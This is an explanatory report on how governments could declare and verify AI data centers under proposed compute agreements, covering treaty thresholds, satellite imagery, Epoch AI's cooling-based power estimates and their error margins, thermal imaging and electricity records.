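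The EU scheme shows that a government can make private companies fill in much of the specimen form, even for sites far smaller than Abilene. But it would leave large gaps as a declaration to rivals, because outsiders cannot compare a national total with a satellite image of one building, and the exemption covers the sites that would worry a rival most. The reports are also about energy, so they do not separate AI chips from other computers.

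The United States may soon have a similar register. On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 MW or more, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The survey would cover about 1,400 respondents and replace estimates of data centers' power use with data from each facility. The public can comment until January 26, 2027.

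### Two proposed agreements

Scher and colleagues propose a much lower threshold than either register. Under their draft, countries would declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At Abilene's power use per H100-equivalent, 16 of them use about 13 kilowatts, roughly an eighth of what one modern Nvidia rack uses.

The draft uses this number to support a ban on training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second, and the draft assumes that training runs at half that speed. Sixteen H100s would therefore need two years to reach the limit, which is too long for most violators. The table applies the same arithmetic to larger sites and uses Abilene's ratio to convert between power and chips. It treats the American survey's 1 MW as IT power.

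| Threshold | H100-equivalents | IT power | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 16 | 0.013 MW | 2 years |
| EU reporting | about 620 | 0.5 MW | 19 days |
| Proposed US survey | about 1,240 | 1 MW | 9 days |
| Intelligence agencies can probably find the site | 10,000 | 8 MW | 28 hours |
| The site is hard to hide | 100,000 | 81 MW | under 3 hours |

The last two rows are based on Scher and colleagues' judgment of what states could find. They are unsure whether states could find sites with 1,000 chips, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A list that relied on outside observation could therefore include only sites with at least roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but a site just under that size could break the proposed ban in little more than a day. The draft fills this gap with inspectors, sales records, whistleblowers and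 domestic police powers. Better algorithms would widen the gap, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, according to an estimate the draft cites.

Each country would have 120 days to gather its covered chips into declared facilities and submit a register of their location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days. To transfer any chips, it would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that an owner could not report working chips as broken and install them elsewhere.

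Scher and colleagues also consider phasing in the duty to declare. States could declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. The first lists would contain the sites that rivals could check most easily, but states would have more time to hide smaller clusters.

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a broader bargain called Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia, and move nearly all of them to licensed "whitesites", data centers that each side's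 auditors could inspect.

The Plan A team expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, and Rodriguez and Cox report in their account of the plan that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centers that states could declare. Missing 1.5% would still leave 1.5 million of every 100 million H100-equivalents untraced, more than Abilene has today. Auditors could at least compare the declarations with sales records. If Nvidia had shipped more chips to a country than its whitesites contained, the country would have to account for the rest.

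Plan A's supporters describe it as an agreement that works without trust, but Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its computing capacity, the inspectors, and the monitoring equipment. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, work on physical inspection and reliable reporting either has not started or is not on track.

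*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan would make computing capacity visible to both governments but has no procedure for settling their disagreements. At one point in the scenario, the two presidents resolve a dispute over a new training method by bargaining and threatening each other. A reply from the plan's side argues that handling disputes case by case is better than having no agreement, and asks for suggestions to improve on it. For disputes over a list of sites, negotiators could copy New START's consultative commission.

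## What satellite images show during construction and after

Satellite images are the main evidence for several fields in the specimen entry, including the site's boundary, cooling equipment and stage of construction. Most of these images are optical, meaning that a sensor on the satellite records sunlight reflected from the ground, and the result looks like a photograph taken from above.

### Resolution, frequency and price

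An image's resolution is the length of ground that one pixel covers. At 10 m per pixel, a computer hall 300 m long is 30 pixels long, and a parked car shares a single pixel with the tarmac around it. At 50 cm the car is about nine pixels long, and at 30 cm about fifteen. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Methodology* and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

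| Resolution | Usual source | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2, a free European program | Cleared land, new roads, large buildings and their roofs |
| 50 cm | Commercial satellites | Chillers, generators, substations and vehicles |
| 30 cm | The sharpest commercial satellites | The number of fans on many cooling units |

Improving image resolution from 50 cm to 30 cm matters mostly for cooling equipment. Analysts want to count the fans on this equipment to help estimate a site's power. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, the cooling tower fans are 5.5 m across, or 11 pixels at 50 cm. Chiller fans are often less than a meter across, so they are at most two pixels wide at 50 cm and about three at 30 cm.

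Sentinel-2 photographs most places every few days. Planet Labs, a company in San Francisco, has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the world's land once a day, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Those daily images are coarser than 50 cm, so a customer who needs a sharp image usually buys one from an archive or pays a company to point a satellite at the site. Google Earth offers sharp images free, but only for dates Google chooses.

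Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent sharp image of one site can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Governments can easily afford this, though it is a lot for a volunteer. At $1,000 an image, monthly pictures of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $1.2 million a year. Searching a whole country is far more expensive. Even at $15 per square kilometer, photographing all of China once would cost more than $140 million.

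Sharp images should become more plentiful. In September 2026, Planet opened a factory in Berlin for satellites in the 30 cm class, whose output can expand to 60 satellites a year (Planet Labs, *Planet Opens State-of-the-Art Satellite Manufacturing in Berlin*, 2026).

### From cleared land to a working hall

The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages: site clearing, hall layout, foundations, steel frame, roof, wall panels, cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning, when engineers test everything before opening. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, but some of that time is spent on design and permits, before there is anything to photograph.

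Cleared land is easy to see even at 10 m per pixel, because bare soil differs in color from fields or forest. But it is weak evidence of an opening date, since the project could still be a warehouse and the developer could stop work. Microsoft, for example, paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Roads and building outlines give a better idea of how large the site will be, but the opening is probably still more than a year away.

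Before the roof goes on, satellite images of a data center's foundations can reveal how the owner plans to arrange the racks, which lets analysts roughly estimate the number of rows. The roof then hides the foundations permanently, so a state that wanted to check an entry years later would need an image from the right few weeks. This is a good reason to photograph a declared site regularly from the start, even when nothing about it seems suspicious.

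Analysts can date the steel frame and roof more easily than any other stage. A finished roof is a large, pale surface that appears in free Sentinel-2 images within days. Much of the later work is indoors, and wall panels are hard to see from directly overhead, so a site can look almost unchanged for months while electricians work inside.

Rows of chillers and a finished substation are good signs that a hall will open soon, since an owner has little reason to buy such expensive equipment long before the computers arrive. Large sites usually open one hall at a time, so analysts have to look for this equipment beside each hall. They can forecast an opening better from several images taken over time than from one, because the time between earlier stages indicates how fast the builder is working.

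Starting up a data center leaves few traces outdoors, so Epoch AI's analysts look for indirect signs, such as an end to building work around the equipment. At Colossus 2, they noted that a battery facility looked complete and the gas turbines looked connected. They combined this with posts by Elon Musk to conclude that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Satellite images alone would not have supported such an exact number.

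### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, a computer hall is a very large building with a flat, pale roof, and so are many warehouses and factories. Epoch AI identifies data centers by a combination of three features:

- **Cooling units** stand beside the building or on its roof. They are rectangular, with fans on top that sometimes look like dark holes. Cooling towers have a few large fans, and air-cooled chillers have many small ones.
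- **Backup generators** usually stand in evenly spaced rows along the sides of the building. They look like shipping containers without fans, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
- **A substation** connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is typically an open gray lot with transformers, steel frames and cables.

None of these features is enough alone to identify a data center. A factory may need a substation and cooling towers, and a hospital has backup generators, but few other buildings need enough generators to keep a city-sized load running through a power cut. A warehouse usually has trucks and loading bays around its edges instead of this equipment.

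The substation varies most between countries. In China it is often inside a plain rectangular building, so an analyst has to look for the power lines coming out. Owners in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also put substations indoors to protect them from the heat. An analyst trained only on American sites could easily miss these indoor substations. A substation next to a data hall may serve a different customer, and a site may have no power plant of its own because its electricity comes from far away.

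Building and cooling designs also vary by company. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one such data center can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power. Meta has put some of its computers at New Albany, Ohio, in weatherproof tents. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, so only their cooling towers are visible.

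Companies tend to repeat their designs, which makes their later sites easier to recognize. After The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff searched images of the county and found new buildings on a large area of cleared land. The buildings matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. But the staff knew which county to search. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centers without some idea of where to look, because the buildings can be too generic.

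### A company's claims against the images at Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists tested how well satellite images can check a builder's statements at Ajman in the UAE, where Khazna Data Centers is building a 100 MW site. Khazna's backer, the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, published the original plan in *Khazna Announces the UAE's First AI-Optimized Data Center* (2024). The site would have 20 halls of 5 MW each and cover 100,000 square meters. The study used eight free images, six from Google Earth and two from Sentinel-2 (October 2024 and November 2025).

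| Date | Khazna's statement | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | None yet | Two fenced construction yards and temporary storage |
| October 14, 2024 | Next day: ground broken, opening by the third quarter of 2025 | The outline of the site and disturbed soil |
| November 16, 2024 | – | An early stage of a paved road |
| April 3, 2025 | – | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east |
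| April 21, 2025 | Steel structures complete, first phase due in December 2026 | – |
| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | – | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark base layer |
| August 22, 2025 | – | Steel close to complete, with the eastern end still exposed |
| November 13, 2025 | – | A roof well under way |

Khazna's first claim, that it had broken ground, was accurate. An image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed soil in the right place. A free image, at 10 m per pixel, could confirm little more than that.

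Khazna's claim about the steel was at least four months early, since later images show the steel still unfinished in August. The April 3 image alone cannot prove this, because Khazna had another 18 days to work before its statement. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". But by August two trade outlets, Data Center Dynamics and Gulf Construction, had repeated the claim, and a reader could have mistaken their articles for independent confirmation.

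The promised opening date was even less accurate. Khazna had said that the site would take 15 months to build and would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. Fifteen months from the announcement would have been January 2026, so the two promises were consistent only if the 15 months began by June 2024 or some halls were to open early. On August 22, with less than six weeks of the quarter left, the frame was still incomplete. By then Khazna had postponed the first phase to December 2026, in the same statement in which it exaggerated progress on the steel. The study describes the new date as much more realistic.

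The dispute over "steel structures" at Ajman suggests that the construction field on a declaration form should ask about something visible from above, such as whether a frame covers the whole foundation of a named building. A rival state could then check the answer against a satellite image. Images could not settle arguments over whether a building was "substantially complete". Ajman is only one site, though, and Khazna was addressing customers and investors, who may expect some optimism. A government would probably word a formal declaration more carefully.

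The study was also limited to the images Google offered, and the first two sharp ones were taken more than six months apart. A state that ordered its own images could have dated the steel's appearance to within a week or two.

### What stays out of sight

Once the roof is on, optical images show almost nothing about the computers. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because analysts can hardly determine the number, type or power use of the chips from them. The Federation of American Scientists agrees about the chips but considers the images valuable for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. The two positions are compatible because an image can support a declaration's entry for chillers without testing its entry for chips.

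Satellite images reveal less about a site's computing capacity after a building opens. An owner could replace old chips with new ones that do more computing with the same electricity. Going from New Carlisle's computing per watt to Abilene's, for example, would raise a site's capacity by 57%. If the cooling equipment didn't have to change, images from before and after the upgrade would look the same, and other states would learn of it only from the owner's declaration or from sources such as sales records.

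Satellite images do not identify a data center's tenants, and AI companies that rent computers from firms such as Oracle and Amazon often keep the terms secret. It is just as hard to see what kind of work the computers are doing, because a hall training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Cars in the parking lot show only that staff are probably there. Heat images can help show whether a hall is running.

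Satellite images still show outdoor additions after a data center opens. An October 2025 image of xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis shows what are probably mobile containers on an unpaved lot, a sign that building work may have continued after the site opened. New chillers or another hall would be easier to see.

### Clouds and limits on sales

Clouds and smoke block optical images. This is mostly a minor problem in dry places such as Abilene and Ajman, but it could cause long gaps in coverage at tropical sites such as DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia. Radar satellites can see through cloud because they send out radio waves, which pass through it, and record the echoes. Their images are harder to read, but they could at least show whether a large building had gone up.

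Governments can also restrict the sale of images, as the United States did during its 2026 war with Iran. On March 6, Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days, and it soon extended the delay to fourteen. On April 4 it began withholding them indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same. The stated fear was that Iran would use the images to choose targets. Planet's first delays covered the Gulf states, so they would have included new images of Ajman.

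American law allows the government to order such a halt. Since 1992, every commercial satellite operator in the country has needed a license with a "shutter control" clause for national security. The government has never formally used the clause, but in 2026 it relied on requests. Companies find these hard to refuse because the government is their largest customer, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

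The limits have since eased. In October, Apollo Mapping, a company that resells satellite images, told customers in its notice *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the blocked zones had shrunk significantly. Those zones had also included some places in Europe and North America. By late November, Planet had restored part of its Middle East coverage, but the House Intelligence Committee had asked for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

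The United States and China could still check each other's declarations during such a halt with their own satellites. A smaller country or an international body that depended on American companies would find this harder. It could turn to European or Chinese sellers, and Chinese companies were among those that quickly offered images of the blocked areas in 2026. But it might then be buying evidence from one of the parties to the dispute. An agreement on declarations could reduce this risk by extending the old rule against interfering with satellites to cover sales of images of declared sites.

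Free images are another safeguard. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how The Washington Post assessed damage to American bases during the war. The Post's reporters found 128 satellite images that Iranian media had published and checked 109 of them against free Sentinel-2 images. A state could attach its own sharp images to a declaration, and any other country could check the buildings in them the same way. But at 10 m per pixel, Sentinel-2 images are too coarse to confirm the number of chillers or their fans.

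## Estimating power and computing capacity from cooling equipment

Outsiders can estimate a data center's power by counting its outdoor cooling equipment, since it must be able to remove the computers' heat. Epoch AI has published a method for converting the count into megawatts and then into H100-equivalents. The first conversion relies on engineering data and works fairly well. The second also requires a guess about the type of chip.

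### From fans to chips

An analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment in an image, then counts the units and the fans on each one. Fan diameter and the unit's floor space can matter too. To estimate how much heat a unit of a given size can remove, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models to them. It uses separate models for air-cooled chillers and cooling towers because towers evaporate water, which carries away much more heat than dry air blowing over a coil.

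A site's cooling capacity is the capacity of one cooling unit multiplied by the number of units. This is somewhat more than the power the computers use (IT power), because power supplies and lights also give off heat. Epoch AI therefore divides cooling capacity by a "cooling overhead" to get IT power, then multiplies IT power by the peak PUE to get facility power.

Nobody can see peak PUE from above, so Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other owners unless it has better evidence. It based these values partly on industry figures for ordinary PUE, which is an average over time. Data centers of 30 MW or more average 1.44, according to the Uptime Institute, while Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025. Peak PUE should be slightly higher than the average because cooling equipment uses the most power on hot days. Assuming 1.4 for a site whose true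 value was 1.2 would make the estimate of facility power 17% too high.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the equipment around it. An AI server also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, so it uses more power than its AI chips alone. The server overhead is the ratio of the server's power to that of its AI chips. Other computing equipment at the site adds another 14%, which Epoch AI calls the IT overhead. For Nvidia's GB200 racks, the two overheads multiply to 1.74, so a chip that uses 1,200 watts needs about 2,090 watts of IT power. Epoch AI applies the same 1.74 to other companies' chips, which is more a convenient assumption than a measurement.

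The table works through the whole calculation for an invented site with 60 chillers.

| Result | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity | Capacity per unit × number of units | 2 MW × 60 = 120 MW |
| IT power | Cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead | 120 MW ÷ 1.2 = 100 MW |
| Facility power | IT power × peak PUE | 100 MW × 1.4 = 140 MW |
| Number of chips | IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead) | 100 MW ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) = about 47,900 |
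| H100-equivalents | Number of chips × speed of one chip ÷ speed of an H100 | 47,900 × 2.5 = about 120,000 |

The speeds in the last row come from manufacturers' data sheets, which are easy to misread. Nvidia usually quotes the speed for a mode called sparsity, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. This doubles the quoted speed but doesn't help with most work. Epoch AI therefore halves the H100's listed 3.958 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second to 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Product names can also make chip counts ambiguous. One GB200 contains two B200 chips, so a company that announces 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, it usually means 50,000.

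Epoch AI sometimes learns the type of chip from a company statement. Otherwise it infers the type from its estimates of which chips each company has bought, assuming that a chip is in use about three months after its sale. For a Microsoft building that opened by mid-2025, this suggests Nvidia's B200. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, it suggests a mix of two generations of TPU. This reasoning could be circular, because Epoch AI's estimate of xAI's chips came from studying xAI's data centers. Epoch AI tries to avoid this by using only the ownership data that is independent of its data center research.

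If Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it can reverse the calculation and estimate IT power from the chips. It trusts this estimate more than one based on fans, but companies seldom publish the numbers needed for it.

### A permit for Google's cooling towers

Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good test of the cooling model because a permit document gives the capacity of the towers. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model's estimate for these 14 fans is 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, or about 15 MW per fan.

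The permit figure is a flow of water, 144,480 gallons per minute. Engineers conventionally count three gallons per minute as one cooling tower ton, which is 15,000 British thermal units per hour, or 4,396 watts:

- 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The model's estimate is within 1% of this figure. But the convention for converting water flow to heat assumes that the tower cools the water by 10°F (5.6°C). If Google's towers cooled it by half as much, they would remove half the heat. The match therefore shows that the model can usefully estimate a tower's nominal size from its fans, but it does not confirm how much heat leaves the building.

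That heat is probably far below the nominal cooling capacity of 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the IT power of each building there at 79 MW, which implies about 95 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. Google may have installed spare towers or may run them below capacity, and some of the gap could be error in the 79 MW estimate. An analyst who divided the nominal cooling capacity by 1.2 would get 175 MW of IT power, more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

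### Six estimates for Abilene

Epoch AI had six figures for the facility power of each building at Stargate Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports of power capacity and others from Epoch's cooling and chip models. Across the eight buildings, the difference between the lowest and highest figures would be 408 MW, which is more than two buildings would use even on the highest estimate.

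Based on its judgment of the sources, Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value, although the middle of the range is 165 MW. Two rough checks support the 147 MW figure. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes a 200 MW substation and a 1 GW substation, together enough for 150 MW per building, although the site also has gas turbines. It also puts 50,000 GB200 chips in Building 1. At 2,090 watts each, they would need about 104 MW of IT power, or 146 MW for the facility at a peak PUE of 1.4.

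In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 MW, to its customer. That is 103 MW per building, the same as Epoch AI's figure for IT power. The match supports the figure for Abilene but is weak evidence that counting fans is a reliable method. Crusoe, the site's developer, had already reported 103 MW per building, so the agreement is between two companies working on the same project.

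A state that combined several sources in this way would have to check where each figure came from. It could use a permit and a satellite image to correct each other, since a permit may describe an outdated plan and an image shows what the owner has installed.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI gives several figures for the accuracy of its method, ranging from almost no error to a factor of two. They differ mainly because they compare different things. The last column applies each figure to a site estimated at 500 MW.

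| Comparison | Result | Range of true values |
|---|---|---|
| Two cases with a known cooling capacity | Nearly exact | About 500 MW |
| Cases with some other reference value | Estimates were 77% to 118% of the reference | 424 to 649 MW |
| Further analysis of IT power estimates | Within a factor of 1.4, 80% of the time | 357 to 700 MW for four sites in five |
| Manufacturers' specifications | Up to a factor of 2 too high or too low | 250 to 1,000 MW |

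Estimates based on cooling equipment could be off by a factor of two because the same unit can remove very different amounts of heat depending on the temperatures and how the owner runs it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that an analyst can count the fans in a satellite image but cannot tell how fast they are turning. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

The range of 77% to 118% probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. Some of the reference values are estimates, such as IT power calculated from a number of chips. Epoch AI also used the reference values to tune its model, and the largest error was bigger before tuning. A model tends to do better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones. For a site that nobody has checked, the factor of 1.4 is a safer guide, though one site in five would still fall outside it.

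Power is harder to estimate at some sites, such as Colossus, xAI's first site in Memphis, which uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI's estimates of its power ran from about 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists, while the published capacity was 300 MW. That range includes the published figure, but it also includes a capacity 50% higher.

When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it wrote that it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins" by combining images with permits and hardware specifications. That is fair for Abilene, where companies have disclosed a lot, but it would overstate the precision of estimates based only on satellite images.

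Estimates of growth should be more accurate than estimates of size. If an owner builds a second hall with the same chillers as the first, an error in the estimated capacity of each chiller affects both halls equally, and an analyst can still see that the site has doubled. Shared errors become a problem when analysts add up a company's sites. If the model overestimates the capacity of one type of Google cooling tower by 20%, it will do so at every site that uses that type, and the errors will not cancel out.

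### Equipment the model cannot read

In the largest mistake Epoch AI has described, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and applied the model for towers. The model included heat that evaporating water would carry away from each fan unit, but the condensers used only air, so the estimate came out at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. This made the analysts suspect an error, and they later learned what the equipment was. They might not have noticed a mistake that turned 100 MW into 200 MW.

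The method does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside to count, so Epoch AI leaves them out of its cooling model. This is a serious gap, because Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI data centers. Analysts have to rely on permits and company statements for these buildings. A state that wanted to make its sites hard to measure could copy the design, at least until its racks used too much power for the design to cool them.

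Cooling equipment also becomes less informative as sites get smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit at about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The computers could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but they would need large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a building that small with such large cooling equipment would stand out.

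At 1 MW, the owner would more likely use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 MW, the whole installation could fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary-looking air conditioners. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW limit rests on a single study of satellite images. Intelligence agencies may be able to recognize smaller sites.

### Why megawatts are not computing capacity

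Even a perfect estimate of a site's power would leave its computing capacity very uncertain. Google's Omaha site has an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or about 840 per megawatt. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's Chinese site has 81,000 on 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt. An analyst who applied Google's ratio to Horinger's power would estimate about 143,000 H100-equivalents, 76% too many.

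Most of the difference probably comes from the chips, since Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C do fewer calculations per watt than Google's newer TPUs. Empty racks may also contribute. Epoch AI reduces its estimate of the number of chips at Horinger because only about 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied. An analyst could not tell from the roof and cooling towers whether the racks were occupied.

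Computing capacity per megawatt can also rise within a single site as chips improve. Epoch AI gives every building at Omaha the same 79 MW of IT power, but the estimated computing capacity rises sharply from one building to the next. The table gives the capacity each building adds.

| Omaha building | Estimated opening | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | about 510 |
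| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | about 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | about 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 304,000 | about 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 401,000 | about 5,080 |

If Google completes the site as Epoch AI expects, the fifth building will have ten times the computing capacity of the first, with the same power. The last two rows are forecasts for buildings that Google had not started in May 2026, so they could easily be wrong. But the first three rows show a similar trend, with computing capacity per megawatt rising about 1.6-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites the same rate for the performance per watt of AI chips in general, but this is not independent confirmation because both figures come from Epoch AI's data on chips.

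At that rate, an analyst who assumes a building's chips are a year newer than they are will overestimate its computing capacity by about 60%. This error is larger than the factor of 1.4 that usually covers the error in the power estimate. If the power estimate is also too high by that factor, the final figure will be more than twice the true one. Epoch AI's published error figures are for power, so they do not include errors from misidentifying the chips.

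### Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024, about a year before Epoch AI's database appeared, Heim and Pilz doubted that satellite images could reveal the number, type or power use of a data center's chips. Later work has best answered the doubt about power. The results from Omaha and Abilene show that an analyst can estimate how much power a large site could use if the cooling equipment is visible and the analyst identifies it correctly.

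The site's actual power use is harder to establish, because a hall with half its servers switched off has the same chillers as a busy one. Satellite images sometimes show colored fringes around the blades of a turning fan. Epoch AI used such fringes at Horinger to judge when buildings had opened. The fringes suggest that the fans are running but give little indication of how much heat they are removing.

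Analysts can estimate the number of chips from IT power only if they know the chip type, and Heim and Pilz were largely right that the type is hard to determine from images. Epoch AI has made progress by adding sales estimates and company statements rather than by getting more information from the images. This works well for an American company whose purchases analysts can follow, but it would work less well for a government that bought chips through intermediaries or made its own and said nothing about them.

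Epoch AI's formulas assume that a building contains AI chips and assign all of its IT power to AI, so they would count a 100 MW hall of ordinary web servers as a large AI site. Cooling equipment can help tell the two apart, because AI racks produce much more heat than ordinary server racks in the same floor space. At Horinger, Epoch AI judged that two of the campus's three zones had enough cooling capacity to indicate AI work and left out the third.

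Scher and Thiergart agree that cooling might distinguish AI data centers from others, but expect that a determined state could hide the difference fairly easily, for example because some H100s work with ordinary air cooling. They favor tracking chips from the factory onward as well as monitoring data centers. The tracking records would give the type and number of chips, and analysts could then estimate power from the cooling equipment and check whether the declared chips would plausibly need that much.

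## Heat, electricity records and permits as further evidence

Counting a site's chillers shows roughly how much power it could use, but not whether it is running. Thermal images can help determine that. Electricity records and permits give capacity figures that do not depend on counting cooling equipment, and they sometimes reveal a project before construction starts.

### Heat seen from above

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces give off more. A thermal infrared sensor on a satellite measures the radiation rising from each patch of ground. Analysts correct the reading for the effect of the atmosphere and convert it into a surface temperature. *Wildfire Propagation Modeling using Satellite-Derived Parameters and Generalized Elliptical Frames* (2025) describes this method for monitoring fires.

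Free thermal images are too coarse for most data centers. America's Landsat captures surface temperatures at 100 m per pixel every 16 days, to within about 3°C, according to *HeatMat* (2026). A whole row of chillers can fit within one pixel. The British company SatVu sells images at 3.5 m per pixel, so a large chiller or transformer covers at least a few pixels. It launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026.

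When a hall starts up, its chillers and transformers become warmer than their surroundings, and its roof and walls may too. Telling a busy hall from an idle one is harder, because idle servers still use electricity. *Dynamic Stability Assessment of Grid-Connected Data Centers Powered by Small Modular Reactors* (2026) assumes that idle computers draw half their peak power. At that rate, a hall whose computers draw 100 MW at peak would still give off about 50 MW of heat when idle. The assumption is for ordinary processors, and AI chips may draw a smaller share of their peak power when idle.

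Temperature is also a poor measure of how much heat a site releases. Suppose 10,000 square meters of chillers remove 100 MW of heat, with their surfaces at 37°C and their surroundings at 27°C. The extra infrared radiation from the chillers is only about 0.6 MW. Nearly all the heat leaves in moving air, which the sensor barely registers. The owner could cool the surfaces by running the fans faster, and the site would still release just as much heat.

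Several other things confuse the reading:

- **Cooling type.** Evaporation can make cooling towers look cooler than dry chillers doing the same work.
- **Weather.** Wind and rain cool surfaces, and thick cloud blocks thermal infrared altogether. On a hot day, chillers run hotter even if the computers are doing no more than usual.
- **Time of day.** Sunshine warms roofs and parking lots. HotSat-2 also uses mid-wave infrared, as Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, point out, and reflected sunlight adds to daytime readings in that band. Night images are easier to interpret.

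In principle, analysts could correct for these effects by comparing thermal images with a site's measured power. But AI data centers rarely publish measurements of the electricity their cooling systems use, according to *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026).

### SatVu's claims

SatVu advertises its images to investors as a way to check when a data center opens. It claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that heat often reveals an opening days or weeks before a public announcement. As an example, it shows an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and identifies the substation units and cooling equipment that are running.

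The claim is plausible, since a transformer is warm only under load. But SatVu published the image without any power readings from the site, so the image does not show how accurate the method is. The company also advertises continuous monitoring "regardless of weather", but thermal satellites cannot image the ground through cloud. Its figure of up to 20 visits a day is for a future group of satellites, according to *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026).

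No one seems to have published an independent test comparing satellite thermal images with a data center's known power use. The Federation of American Scientists lists the method as a subject for future research. Until someone tests it, a state could reasonably use a thermal image as evidence that a declared hall is on or off, but not to dispute the declared number of megawatts.

### The electricity trail

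The first electricity record of a data center is usually a connection request, in which the developer asks a utility for a certain amount of power. Requests can appear years before a site opens, but developers often apply in several places for one project, and many projects never go ahead. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, reported new requests for power in 2024, and Epoch AI found that many were for large data centers.

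The utility may then build a substation, whose rating limits how much power the site can draw from the grid. Outsiders could check this closely at Colossus, xAI's first site in Memphis. In July 2024, the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, marked an existing 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one on a satellite image. A later image shows a third substation about as large as the planned one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

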